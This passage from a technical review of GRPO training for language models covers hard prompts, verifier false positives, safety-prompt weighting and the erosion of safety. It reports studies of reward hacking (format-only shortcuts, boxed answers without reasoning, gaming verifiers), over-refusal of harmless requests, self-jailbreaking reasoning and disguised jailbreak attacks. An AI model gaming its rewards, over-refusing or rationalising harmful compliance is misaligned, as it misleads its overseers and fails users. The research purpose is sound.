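The rarity of correct answers does not seem to fully explain why some problems are unlearnable. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues fixed every group at one correct answer and seven wrong ones, reusing stored correct answers where necessary. This slowed progress on the learnable problems, but they still improved faster than the unlearnable ones. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64, did not meaningfully raise their reward. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model helped the other problems but not these. Loosening the clipping limit or removing the KL penalty made no difference.

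Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents the unlearnable problems badly. They averaged the gradients of each problem's correct answers and measured how closely the averages for different problems pointed in the same direction. When two problems have similar gradients, training on one also helps with the other. The unlearnable problems' gradients had little similarity to those of the other training problems, or to each other. Training on new problems that called for the same strategy did not help much, and the model learned to solve subproblems without learning to solve the originals.

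*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* repeated the experiment with the smallest model and found that the model does improve on the unlearnable problems, at about a third of its rate on the learnable ones.

| Problems | Rise in success rate per 100 steps | Mixed groups per problem in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38.0 points | 5.26 |
| Learnable | 11.2 points | 3.13 |
| Unlearnable | 4.2 points | 2.14 |

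Testing saved checkpoints with 256 answers per problem gave a larger gain for the unlearnable problems, 12 to 13 points over 120 steps. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but it is not zero. The reanalysis also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while the original scripts allowed 5,120.

The reanalysis shows that the unlearnable problems do get usable updates, but fewer than the learnable ones, which explains part of the gap. Per mixed group, they still improve only 55% as much as the learnable problems. Even the 22% of unlearnable problems that had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem improved slowly. GRPO's division by σ doesn't hold the unlearnable problems back either, because it enlarges their advantages slightly more than those of easy problems.

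The evidence from gradients is weaker than it first appeared. An average over a few correct answers is noisy, and noise makes two gradients look less similar. Out of 200 attempts, the unlearnable problems had a median of 8 correct answers and the easy ones had 65. In the raw data, gradients were 2.33 times as similar among easy problems as among unlearnable ones. With 11 correct answers per problem in both groups, the ratio fell to 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.26 to 1.88. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had that many correct answers, and those were the easier ones, so the ratio for the whole set could be higher. (The set itself is also unstable, since labels based on a few dozen answers often change when someone repeats the measurement.)

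Some of the remaining gap may come from measuring progress in percentage points. If training raises the log-odds of success by 1, a success rate of 2% rises to 5.3%, while one of 8% rises to 19.1%. In percentage points, the same amount of learning looks less than a third as fast on the harder problem. Comparing learnable and unlearnable problems that started at the same success rate would show how much this matters.

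Another possibility is that correct and wrong answers to these problems are too alike. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of correct and wrong answers started out very similar on all the hard problems. During training, the gradients came to oppose each other on learnable problems but stayed similar on unlearnable ones. Chen and colleagues take this lasting similarity as evidence that the two kinds of answer don't interfere. However, GRPO's update is proportional to the difference between the average correct gradient and the average wrong one. If the comparison used log-probability gradients, before the advantages gave them opposite signs, high similarity would mean most of the update cancels out.

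The correct answers may also contain little worth learning. The reanalysis could not test this because the answers from training had not been stored. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning in correct answers, and the grades were much lower on unlearnable problems. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It described the region as a flat square, multiplied the square's area of 256 by one eighth without justification, and got the correct answer, 32.

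### Why the hardest prompts did so well in a simulation

In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. This is the most direct support for the claim that dividing by σ helps the model learn hard prompts, but much of the difference probably arises because the division makes updates larger overall. In groups of eight at the same learning rate, it makes the expected update 2.8 times as large for a prompt the model solves 5% of the time and 2.1 times as large for one it solves 50% of the time. If Dr. GRPO's learning rate were roughly doubled to compensate, GRPO's expected update on the harder prompt would be only about a third larger.

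The simulated prompts also had far more chances to improve than real ones do. The simulation sampled every prompt at every step, so each one got 150 groups over the run, whereas the unlearnable problems in the language-model experiment averaged about two mixed groups each.

Because each simulated prompt had its own parameter, every correct answer pushed that parameter in the right direction. In a language model, a correct answer may reinforce a habit that works only once. The simulation shows how fast hard prompts improve when reinforcing a correct answer reliably helps the model solve them again, an assumption that Chen and colleagues' results call into question. Bay and Yearick name a full language-model run as the natural next test.

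### New problems solved, or old ones solved more often

Average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse at hard problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.2%. Its average success rate rises from 25.5% to 47.6%. But its average pass@128, the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts, falls from 86% to 61%, because the model is now much less likely to solve the second problem.

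Pass@k with a large k is a common measure of how many problems a model can solve at all. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* used it to compare 512-step training runs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on hard problems, easy problems and the full MATH training set.

| Training data | OlympiadBench, pass@128 | Minerva, pass@128 | MATH-500, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
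| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on hard problems barely raised the reward on those problems, but it preserved pass@128 better than training on the other two datasets did. Its pass@128 gains over the starting model are small, only one problem on MATH-500. The other two runs lost about five points on Minerva, which is a clearer result.

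When the researchers extended the hard-problem run to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model began to forget easier problems. But pass@128 kept rising on problems that the starting model had never solved. Some of that rise would happen without any training, since a model that fails a problem in every sample may still solve it 1% of the time. The run on the full set showed no comparable rise, though, so training on hard problems probably helped.

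The same trade-off appeared in a small image classifier that the researchers pretrained on digits, some much rarer than others. GRPO training on the rare digits first raised pass@k and then lowered it as the classifier forgot the common ones. When the network started from random parameters, pass@k did not fall, which suggests that what the network learned in pretraining is part of the cause.

Prompts that the model already solves may narrow its range of outputs the most. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. The share of the training budget that went to problems with seven or eight correct answers out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Success on the training problems kept rising after accuracy on held-out problems stopped improving. Groups with eight correct answers have no reward gradient,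 so any reward-driven narrowing from these problems has to come from the groups with seven.

The effect of GRPO also depends on the starting model. Aphale and Liu measured pass@10 on coding problems before and after GRPO, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B dropped by 2 to 15 percentage points, with the largest drop at the checkpoint with the most fine-tuning. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained 0.3 to 2.4 points. Before GRPO, the Qwen checkpoints solved 15% to 19% of problems on a single try and the DeepSeek checkpoints solved 35% to 41%, so the DeepSeek runs had many more mixed groups to learn from.

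### When training on hard prompts does damage

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reported much less favorable results for hard prompts, defined as those the starting model failed in all eight attempts. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on hard prompts alone gave an average accuracy of 30.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for the full dataset. Training without the hard prompts gave better results than training on the full dataset, both for this model and for a 7-billion-parameter one.

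The researchers then trained separate models on one prompt each, using ten easy, ten medium and ten hard prompts. Easy and medium prompts usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard prompts also improved it, but many reduced it sharply, sometimes below its level before training. In a representative case, the model also had to move much further from its starting point to earn a high reward on the hard prompt than on an easier one.

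The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they selected their hard prompts differently. The pass@128 comparison excluded every problem that a trained model still could not solve, so the hard problems that remained were all ones a model could learn to solve. The less favorable study kept every problem that had failed eight times, which can include problems with wrong reference answers and problems that the model gets right only by accident. The studies also used different measures. When a model becomes less reliable on easy problems, its single-answer accuracy drops, but its pass@128 can stay high.

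Evidence from coding is also mixed. *DRIVE* (2025), a study of training data for competitive programming, found that standard training made little progress on the LeetCode problems with the lowest accuracy. Even a model trained on a single hard problem for 60 steps struggled to solve it reliably. But learning one hard problem sometimes improved performance on others, so the researchers added a second training stage with many rollouts on the hardest problems.

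### How false rewards collect on hard prompts

An answer can earn a reward without solving the problem, through a lucky guess, a shortcut or a mistake by the verifier. Let f be the *false-positive rate*, the chance that the verifier rewards a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of rewards that are false is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

| True success rate (p) | False share of rewards, f = 1% | False share of rewards, f = 5% |
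|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 98% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% |
| 5% | 16% | 49% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% |

A verifier that accepts one in a hundred wrong answers does little harm when the model's success rate on a prompt is 50%, but when the success rate is 1%, about half of the verifier's rewards go to wrong answers. Under GRPO, a lone rewarded answer in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible for that group size, whether or not it is correct. The group still contributes less to the update than an evenly split one, which limits the damage from any single group.

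The most extreme case is a prompt that the model cannot solve, perhaps because its reference answer is wrong. With a 1% false-positive rate, about 8% of the prompt's groups of eight contain a reward, and all of those rewards are false. Dynamic sampling keeps these groups and discards the ones with no reward. Prompts with wrong reference answers also end up among the hardest, because the model gets no reward for giving the right answer. If 1% of a pool has wrong reference answers and nearly all of those prompts fall in the hardest tenth, they make up about 10% of that tenth.

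Unanswerable questions create a similar problem if the verifier accepts only a number. Saying that the question has no answer always earns 0, while a guess occasionally earns 1. Every mixed group then teaches the model to guess. The developer can avoid this by rewarding the model for correctly declining to answer.

The chance of guessing correctly depends on the answer format. A random guess is right 0.1% of the time on an AIME problem, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 25% of the time on a question with four options. A four-option question that the model doesn't understand at all therefore looks moderately difficult. A group of eight responses to it will contain both right and wrong answers 90% of the time, and in the large-group limit the question gets 87% of the maximum push. A filter based on success rate would probably keep it.

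### Random errors and repeated ones

False rewards do more harm when the verifier makes the same mistake repeatedly. If every wrong answer has the same chance f of earning a reward, the expected reward on a prompt the model solves with probability p is f + (1 − f)p. Its gradient is (1 − f)∇p, which still points toward solving the problem. The false rewards are spread across different wrong answers, so they mostly add noise.

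Hou tested this on GSM8K by randomly reversing the verifier's verdict while training OLMo-2-1B for 80 steps. Hou also tested a verifier that checked only whether the answer had the right format, then scored all the trained models with the accurate verifier.

| Verifier used in training | Test accuracy | Share of the accurate verifier's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.3% | 0% |
| Accurate | 44.4% | 100% |
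| 10% of verdicts reversed, two seeds | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| Format only, two seeds | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

Reversing 10% of the verifier's verdicts during training did no measurable harm, although the accurate verifier was run with only one seed. With 30% reversed, training kept between 61% and 83% of the gain on a separate set of questions. Errors did much more harm when the same verifiers were used to pick the best of 32 answers. Reversing 10% of verdicts then lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 53.1%, because a single false approval can decide which answer is picked, while training averages over many verdicts.

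Random errors in the verdicts take away much of the extra emphasis that GRPO gives to hard prompts when it divides by σ. In the large-group limit, reversing 10% of verdicts reduces the value that GRPO puts on a unit of improvement to 80% of its original level at p = 0.5, to 50% at p = 0.05 and to 26% at p = 0.01. Without the division, it falls to 80% at every success rate. Hou explains the robustness by saying that GRPO's normalization exactly cancels the effect of random reversals on the expected reward. That would be correct if the reversals only rescaled every reward by the same amount, but they also change the spread of rewards within a group.

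Reversed verdicts also bring more hard prompts into the batch. At a 1% success rate, reversing 10% of verdicts raises the chance of a mixed group of eight from 8% to 60%, and 92% of the rewards then go to wrong answers. Hou's results are not broken down by difficulty, and the model already solved about a fifth of the questions at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about prompts this hard.

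Repeated verifier errors change the direction of training. Let q be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer of a kind that the verifier always accepts. The expected reward is then p + q, and training raises whichever is easier to raise, which on a hard prompt is often q. A shortcut that works on many prompts is also easier to learn because its gradients point the same way on all of them and add up, whereas correct answers to the hardest problems seem to have little in common.

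In an extreme example, Hou's experiment used a verifier that checked only format, and the model earned nearly the maximum reward by following the format in 97% of its answers while solving only about a quarter of the problems. A related test started from a prompt with a success rate of 0.23%, so a step of 256 rollouts contained 0.6 correct answers on average. After 80 steps, one seed reached 8.9% accuracy and the other 1.3%. With so few successes, the outcome depended heavily on which answers happened to be correct early on. In the better run, the model first learned to put its answer in a box and only then improved at arithmetic.

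Models commonly take the shortcut of giving an answer without the reasoning. In the single-prompt experiments described above, one harmful geometry problem required several facts about parallel lines and angles, but the model earned the reward by writing only the boxed answer, 40. Chen and colleagues saw a possible sign of this shortcut in longer runs, where the reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out problems fell. A rising reward on a hard prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to solve problems of that kind.

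*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) counted reward shortcuts on logic tasks at four levels of difficulty and found most of them at the two hardest levels. GPT-5 used relatively few, and smaller models in the same family used more. Olmo 3.1, whose reinforcement learning ran much longer than Olmo 3's, began to use shortcuts that had not appeared with less training. The counts measure how finished models behave on hard tasks, so they don't prove that hard training prompts caused the shortcuts, but they fit the idea that a model turns to shortcuts when it can't earn the reward another way.

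### Keeping the rare successes

Removing every prompt with a high share of false rewards would also remove the true successes on those prompts. GRPO can reinforce only answers the model produces, so a rare correct answer may be the model's only way to learn something it can't yet do. At a 1% success rate and a 1% false-positive rate, about half of the rewards still go to correct answers. The gains on previously unsolved problems and the transfer between hard coding problems suggest that some of these successes are valuable.

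A better verifier removes false rewards and keeps the true ones, and it need not add much computation. At those rates, only about 2% of answers earn a reward, so a slower second check has to examine only that 2%. If it catches nine out of ten false positives and accepts every correct answer, the false share of rewards falls from 50% to 9%. However, the second check has to make different mistakes from the first. Another program that compares the final answer would also approve the boxed 40, but a judge that reads the reasoning might not.

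Capping the advantage affects true and false successes alike. With a cap of +1.73, the usual value for two correct answers in eight, a lone rewarded answer would lose about a third of its advantage. The group's advantages would then sum to a negative number. Bringing the sum back to zero would mean shrinking the wrong answers' penalties too, which would have the same effect as giving the whole prompt less weight. A cap is more useful in large groups, since a lone success among 64 answers has an advantage of +7.9.

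Hints make true successes more common. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 30% and the false-positive rate stays the same, the share of rewards that are false falls from 50% to about 2%. But the model can also learn to copy from the hint, which creates a new shortcut.

Rewriting the prompt is another way to make it easier. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* rewrote each hard problem to supply its answer, hide one of the numbers in the question and ask the model to find that number. Training on the rewritten problems gave an average accuracy of 36.9%, against 30.9% for the original hard problems and 36.7% for the full dataset. Each problem could produce several rewritten versions, so part of the gain may come from more varied data.

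The same researchers tried rewarding internal signs of reasoning. When all the answers in a group had the same reward, the trainer ranked them by how strongly they activated internal features associated with reasoning words, and used the same features to weight individual tokens. Average accuracy reached 38.4%. But this replaces one imperfect verifier with another, because a model could learn to activate the features without reasoning any better.

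Chen and colleagues suggest preparing the model before reinforcement learning. They compared a Llama model with two versions that had received 20 billion tokens of further training. In the further-trained versions, the gradients of hard problems were more similar to those of other problems. They did not test whether the hard problems also became learnable. As with the gap in the original comparison, part of the increase may come from less noisy gradients, because a stronger model gives more correct answers per problem.

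## Checking safety-relevant prompts

A safety prompt is one where the reward depends on the model behaving safely, usually by refusing a harmful request. Group-relative training tends to give these prompts little weight because a model usually responds to each one the same way every time. This follows from how the weights are calculated. There is some evidence that failures go uncorrected as a result, but very little direct evidence that a different weighting would produce a safer model.

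### Why the answers in a group agree

After safety training, a model usually refuses a plainly harmful request in every rollout, but it may comply in every rollout if someone disguises the same request as a scene for a novel. Random sampling changes the wording of an answer more often than it changes the decision to refuse. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes both patterns in training a model to resist disguised attacks, and notes that each produces a gradient near zero.

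Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, so the success rate p is the probability of a safe answer. A group of eight refusals and a group of eight harmful answers both have zero reward variance. The reward part of the update is therefore zero both for a prompt the model always fails and for one it has mastered, although the logged rewards differ.

### One unsafe answer in 1,000

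Suppose the model answers a harmful request unsafely once in 1,000 attempts. Only about one in 125 groups of eight is then mixed. In a typical mixed group, the unsafe answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest penalty possible in GRPO for a group of that size. But the prompt's average push over all its groups is only about 0.6% of the push of a prompt that the model handles safely half the time.

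Changing the divisor makes little difference:

| Divisor | Average push in groups of eight, relative to a prompt at 50% |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Standard deviation of the group | 0.6% |
| Variance of the group | 0.8% |
| Mean of the group | 0.2% |

Dividing by the mean favors hard prompts. A prompt the model nearly always handles safely counts as easy, so its rare failures get the least weight.

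The objective partly explains these low figures, since cutting the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises the success rate by only 0.09 percentage points. A developer whose model receives a million such requests may value that change much more, because it prevents about 900 harmful answers. The log-odds objective, which corresponds to dividing by the variance, gives the change as much weight as raising another prompt's success rate from 50% to 91%. But in groups of eight, even dividing by the variance gives the prompt a push of only 0.8%, because more than 99% of its groups contain no failure to learn from.

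Finding a variant of the prompt that the model fails more often is therefore more efficient than waiting for the rare failure. A difficulty filter can make the problem worse. If it removes prompts that get eight safe answers out of eight, it will remove this prompt 99.2% of the time.

The judge's errors also matter more when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, about 91% of the answers it flags on this prompt will be safe, so most of the large penalties would fall on proper refusals.

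### When the whole group is unsafe

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that often comply with harmful requests. They trained reasoning models from two open families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, on harmful and benign prompts. The distilled models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Training ran for 4,500 steps, each using nine prompts with eight answers per prompt. The researchers updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and their objective included a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each with a coefficient of 1.0.

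In a preliminary study with ordinary GRPO and rewards of 1 and 0, half of the groups contained only unsafe answers. If every prompt were equally hard, this would mean that about 8% of answers were safe. In a later run on Qwen3-8B, 24% of the answers to harmful prompts were safe. At that rate, just 11% of groups would be entirely unsafe under the same assumption. These figures come from different runs, but together they suggest that the model answers some prompts safely much of the time and others almost never.

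With no differences in reward, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus act on an all-unsafe group. Chen and colleagues prove where these two terms lead if every answer within the model's reach is unsafe and earns the same reward. Let β be the weight of the KL penalty and η the weight of the entropy bonus. At the maximum, the following holds for every answer y, where C is the same for all of them:

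$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \alpha \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x) + C, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta + \eta}$$

With equal coefficients, α is one half, so each answer's probability becomes proportional to the square root of its probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives one kind of harmful answer 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time, the shares become 75% and 25%. The answers become more varied but not safer. With no entropy bonus, α is 1 and the shares stay at 90% and 10%.

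The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model can produce only unsafe answers. Suppose instead that it refuses 1% of the time and complies 99% of the time, and count refusal and compliance as one possible answer each. The same formula would then raise the refusal rate from 1% to 9%. Harmful answers usually come in far more versions than refusals do, so in a real model the refusal rate could rise or fall.

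The training runs fit the theorem. On difficult harmful prompts, the share of unsafe answers stayed high while their *semantic entropy* (how much their meanings vary) increased. But the runs used an entropy bonus with an unusually large coefficient of 1.0. Wan and colleagues, for example, used 0.001. A run without the bonus would show whether it caused the increase in variety.

### What plain GRPO achieved

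Chen and colleagues then compared plain GRPO with their method, Beacon. They averaged the rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the rate of *over-refusal*, meaning refusals of harmless requests, on a fourth. The fourth, XSTest, uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| Model | Average error: start | Plain GRPO | Beacon | Over-refusal: start | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
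|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 16.3% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

Plain GRPO reduced the average error in three of the four models, so it had some usable signal to learn from. In the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, it cut the average rate of harmful answers across the three benchmarks from 52% to 13%. The average error rose for Qwen3-4B only because of StrongREJECT, where harmful answers increased from 8.3% to 32.0%. On the other two benchmarks, they fell by 6 and 9 points.

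The jump in over-refusal from 0.4% to 25.6% is a different kind of failure. If the reward measures only safety, refusing and answering a harmless request both earn the full reward. Benign prompts then always produce tied groups, so the reward does nothing to stop the model from extending its refusals from harmful prompts to benign ones.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, tracked over-refusal during safety training. Reward and over-refusal both rose in the first 40 steps. From step 40 to step 100, reward stayed near its maximum while over-refusal kept rising. After that, the policy-gradient loss shrank sharply, leaving little signal to correct the over-refusal. The researchers attribute the pattern to the model learning shortcuts, tying refusal first to the formatting around the prompt and then to sensitive words such as "exploit". Their method includes harmless prompts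 that contain the same words, and it rewards helpful answers to them. Refusing such a prompt lowers the reward, so its groups can contain both high and low rewards. The full method reduced over-refusal by more than 58%.

### Supplying the safe answers

If a model never gives a safe answer to a prompt, the trainer can supply one. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the model write the safe answers itself by adding an instruction before each harmful prompt, which said that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. They kept the answers that a separate safety classifier accepted, then fine-tuned the model to give those answers without the instruction. The method's success suggests that the model could already recognize many of the harmful requests it complied with.

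On Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe lowered the average error from 48.2% to 29.7%, while GRPO reached 37.0%. ThinkSafe took about three hours, including data generation, compared with 21 hours for GRPO. GRPO averaged slightly higher on reasoning benchmarks, at 45.7% compared with 44.0%.

Lee and colleagues also tested a version without the instruction. It sampled five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. This keeps 59% of prompts that the model handles safely 90% of the time, but only 3% of those it handles safely half the time, so training concentrated on the prompts that needed it least. On Qwen3-8B, this version raised the average error slightly, from 19.6% to 21.3%, while the version with the instruction lowered it to 4.5%. The two versions also trained on different answers, and neither used GRPO, but the comparison suggests that selecting prompts by success rate can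 exclude the failures a developer wants to correct.

Beacon combines supplied answers with reinforcement learning. It has four parts:

- A filter pairs the best answer in each group with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, then keeps the three pairs with the largest differences in advantage.
- For every harmful prompt, the trainer also raises the probability of a safe reference answer from ThinkSafe's data.
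- Harmful prompts earn a reward for safety alone, while benign prompts also need a useful and honest answer.
- An extra KL penalty on benign prompts keeps the model close to its original behavior there.

When all eight of the model's own responses are unsafe, only the reference answers show it what a safe response looks like. Results for Qwen3-8B give a rough idea of how much the reference answers matter.

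| Training | Average error | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| ThinkSafe, with no reinforcement learning | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Beacon without reference answers | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Beacon | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The full method scored 13.6 points better than plain GRPO. Without the reference answers, it still scored 10.8 points better, so about four fifths of the improvement doesn't depend on adding a safe answer to groups whose answers were all unsafe.

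The filter alone reduced the error to 5.2%, which is surprising because it drops only two of the eight answers. Much of the improvement could come from the graded safety scores that Beacon's reward model gives, if the plain GRPO run used rewards of 1 and 0 as the preliminary study did. Those rewards leave eight unsafe answers tied, whereas graded scores can rank them by how harmful they are. Graded scores would also let the trainer reinforce an unsafe answer for being less harmful than the others.

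Chen and colleagues argue that the reference answers compensate for the missing signal, because adding them to the filter raised the share of safe answers during training from 24% to 50%. But the version with the other three parts and no reference answers also reached 50%. The ablation results are also inconsistent, because one version has an average error of 2.4% across four benchmarks, but its over-refusal rate of 14.4% alone would add 3.6 points to that average.

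ThinkSafe alone did much better than supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. If both used the same supervised data, the GRPO stage undid much of what the model had learned. The large entropy bonus is a possible cause, because it would keep changing the model even after all responses in each group received the same reward.

### Partial credit for safety judgments

*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) obtained good results using GRPO without supplied answers. It trained models that read both images and text, since a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can be harmful together. The model first labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, then answers or refuses. The reward is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. Otherwise it is between 0.25 and 1, depending on the other two labels and on whether the model acted correctly.

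Eight correct refusals can therefore earn different rewards and still contribute to the update. Eight answers that all misjudge the combination still score 0, so partial credit adds signal on prompts the model mostly handles well but not on those where it completely fails. The training instructions may help more with the failures because they take the model through the safety check step by step, which works like a hint and makes a correct judgment more likely.

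The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of resistance to disguised attacks rose from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100, and its refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 21% to 20%. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose by a similar amount, and its refusal rate fell from 27% to 24%. Rong and colleagues used groups of eight and switched the entropy bonus off. They did not report how many groups were tied, so it is unclear how much partial credit contributed. The results show that GRPO can improve safety without increasing over-refusal when the reward also covers harmless prompts.

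### Does a consistently safe prompt need an update?

Low weight is arguably not a concern for a prompt the model always handles safely, because there is nothing to correct and training effort is better spent on other prompts. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers also can't reward a harmful answer that the model never gives.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) supports this second point with experiments in an environment where harmful behavior could earn reward. Larger chat models with safety training showed little or no harmful exploitation after GRPO. Two base models of about 7 billion parameters that had no safety training learned to exploit the environment about as much as the smallest chat models did. Earlier safety training seems to have protected the larger chat models by making harmful answers too rare to reinforce.

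This protection lasts only while the model keeps refusing. Updates from mathematics or coding prompts change the same parameters that produce refusals, and a safety prompt can't counteract the change in steps that don't sample it. If the prompt stays in the pool, GRPO can start to correct a gradual decline once failures are common enough to produce mixed groups. But a run may sample each prompt only once or twice. If the model goes from always refusing to always complying between the two times a prompt is sampled, its responses have zero advantage both times.

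### Training on reasoning without safety prompts

The most extensive evidence on this kind of drift is fairly reassuring. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared six Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The rate rose by 24.8 points in two models that other developers had instead trained on worked reasoning examples.

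The average hides differences between starting models. Some of the six had no safety training to lose. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in BeaverTails, the largest set, and reinforcement learning lowered this to 52.6% in one run and 38.0% in another. Three models started from instruction-tuned versions that already refused most harmful requests. In the two 7-billion-parameter models, the rate on BeaverTails rose from 14.3% to 14.9% and 17.1%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, well beyond the reported sampling error. That model's results on the other four sets barely changed.

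Cho and colleagues also prove that training leaves safety unchanged if, for each prompt, an answer's correctness is statistically independent of its safety. They derive the best policy for each prompt separately, so the proof doesn't cover the main way safety could drift, where an update on a mathematics prompt changes the model's answers to harmful prompts. All their training used a KL penalty, which many current recipes omit.

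Other studies found more erosion. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on harmless reasoning tasks made models more compliant with harmful requests, and that their reasoning could justify complying by treating a request as less harmful than it seemed. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning data largely prevented this. The study covers reasoning training in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO's weighting.

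A developer's tests can also miss drift. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), models trained to use a search engine still refused most harmful requests or ran harmless searches instead. But when a small trigger made them search first, they produced a series of harmful searches and scored lower on safety than the instruction-tuned models they started from. GRPO lowered safety more than PPO across model families and sizes. PPO uses a value model for its baseline, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that weighting by difficulty caused the difference.

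Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 0.35 on resisting requests involving deception, while an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 0.91. However, DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Cho and colleagues found to be unsafe before any reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing Qwen3-8B, which uses the same parameters with its thinking mode on or off. It scored 0.90 on deception with the mode off and 0.71 with it on. Developers checking for drift should therefore test the mode that users will use.

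### Safety prompts in a mixed run

Including safety prompts in the pool doesn't guarantee them a fixed share of the updates. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on three kinds of puzzle. The kind with the most tied groups was underrepresented in the updates even when the trainer gave it more weight.

Suppose 10% of a pool is safety prompts and the rest is mathematics, and that 95% of the safety groups and 40% of the mathematics groups are tied. After the trainer discards tied groups and refills at random, safety prompts make up only about 0.9% of the batch. To keep them at 10% of a 256-prompt batch, the trainer would have to sample about 900 prompts instead of 470, and more than half of the 900 would be safety prompts.

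Ramesh and colleagues' MT-GRPO, the task-quota method described earlier, adjusts its quotas during training based on each task's rewards and recent improvement. It raised accuracy on the worst-performing task by 16 to 28 points over GRPO and by at least 6 points over DAPO. The experiments did not include safety tasks. A quota would give more weight to safety prompts with mixed results, but it can't help with a prompt the model fails every time.

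Some curricula would shift training the other way. *PAC* (2026) uses the average absolute size of a task's advantages to estimate how much the model can still learn from it, and shows that this average largely explains why update sizes differ between tasks with otherwise similar gradients. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is proportional to the prompt's push, so it conveniently measures how much weight safety prompts receive, but it is a poor guide to how much they need. A curriculum that relied on it alone would treat a task the model always fails as if there were nothing left to learn from it.

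### Would another weighting be safer?

The closest test so far gives little support to the idea that restoring a signal in tied groups is enough. Chen and colleagues tried three existing methods that restore this signal on Qwen3-8B. The methods had average errors of 16.1%, 16.1% and 16.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO's 15.5%. Such methods can make an all-unsafe group contribute to the update, but they don't necessarily show the model how to refuse.

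Jia and colleagues trained a reasoning model for safety with REINFORCE++, which normalizes advantages over the batch, so even tied groups can contribute. The trained model scored higher on a safety benchmark and slightly higher on a mathematics benchmark. Safety training can therefore work without group-relative advantages, but they compared the model with supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether GRPO would have done worse.

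A direct test would train the same model several times on the same prompts, with the same rewards and number of rollouts, and change only the weight of the safety prompts. It would have to measure over-refusal as well as harmful answers, because giving harmful prompts more weight could make a model look safer simply by making it refuse more often.

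## Auditing a training run from its logs

A developer can use a few numbers per group to work out how a run weighted its prompts, without any extra training. The averages that training libraries display by default are not enough, because they combine all domains and don't separate prompts the model has mastered from prompts it always fails.

### What to record

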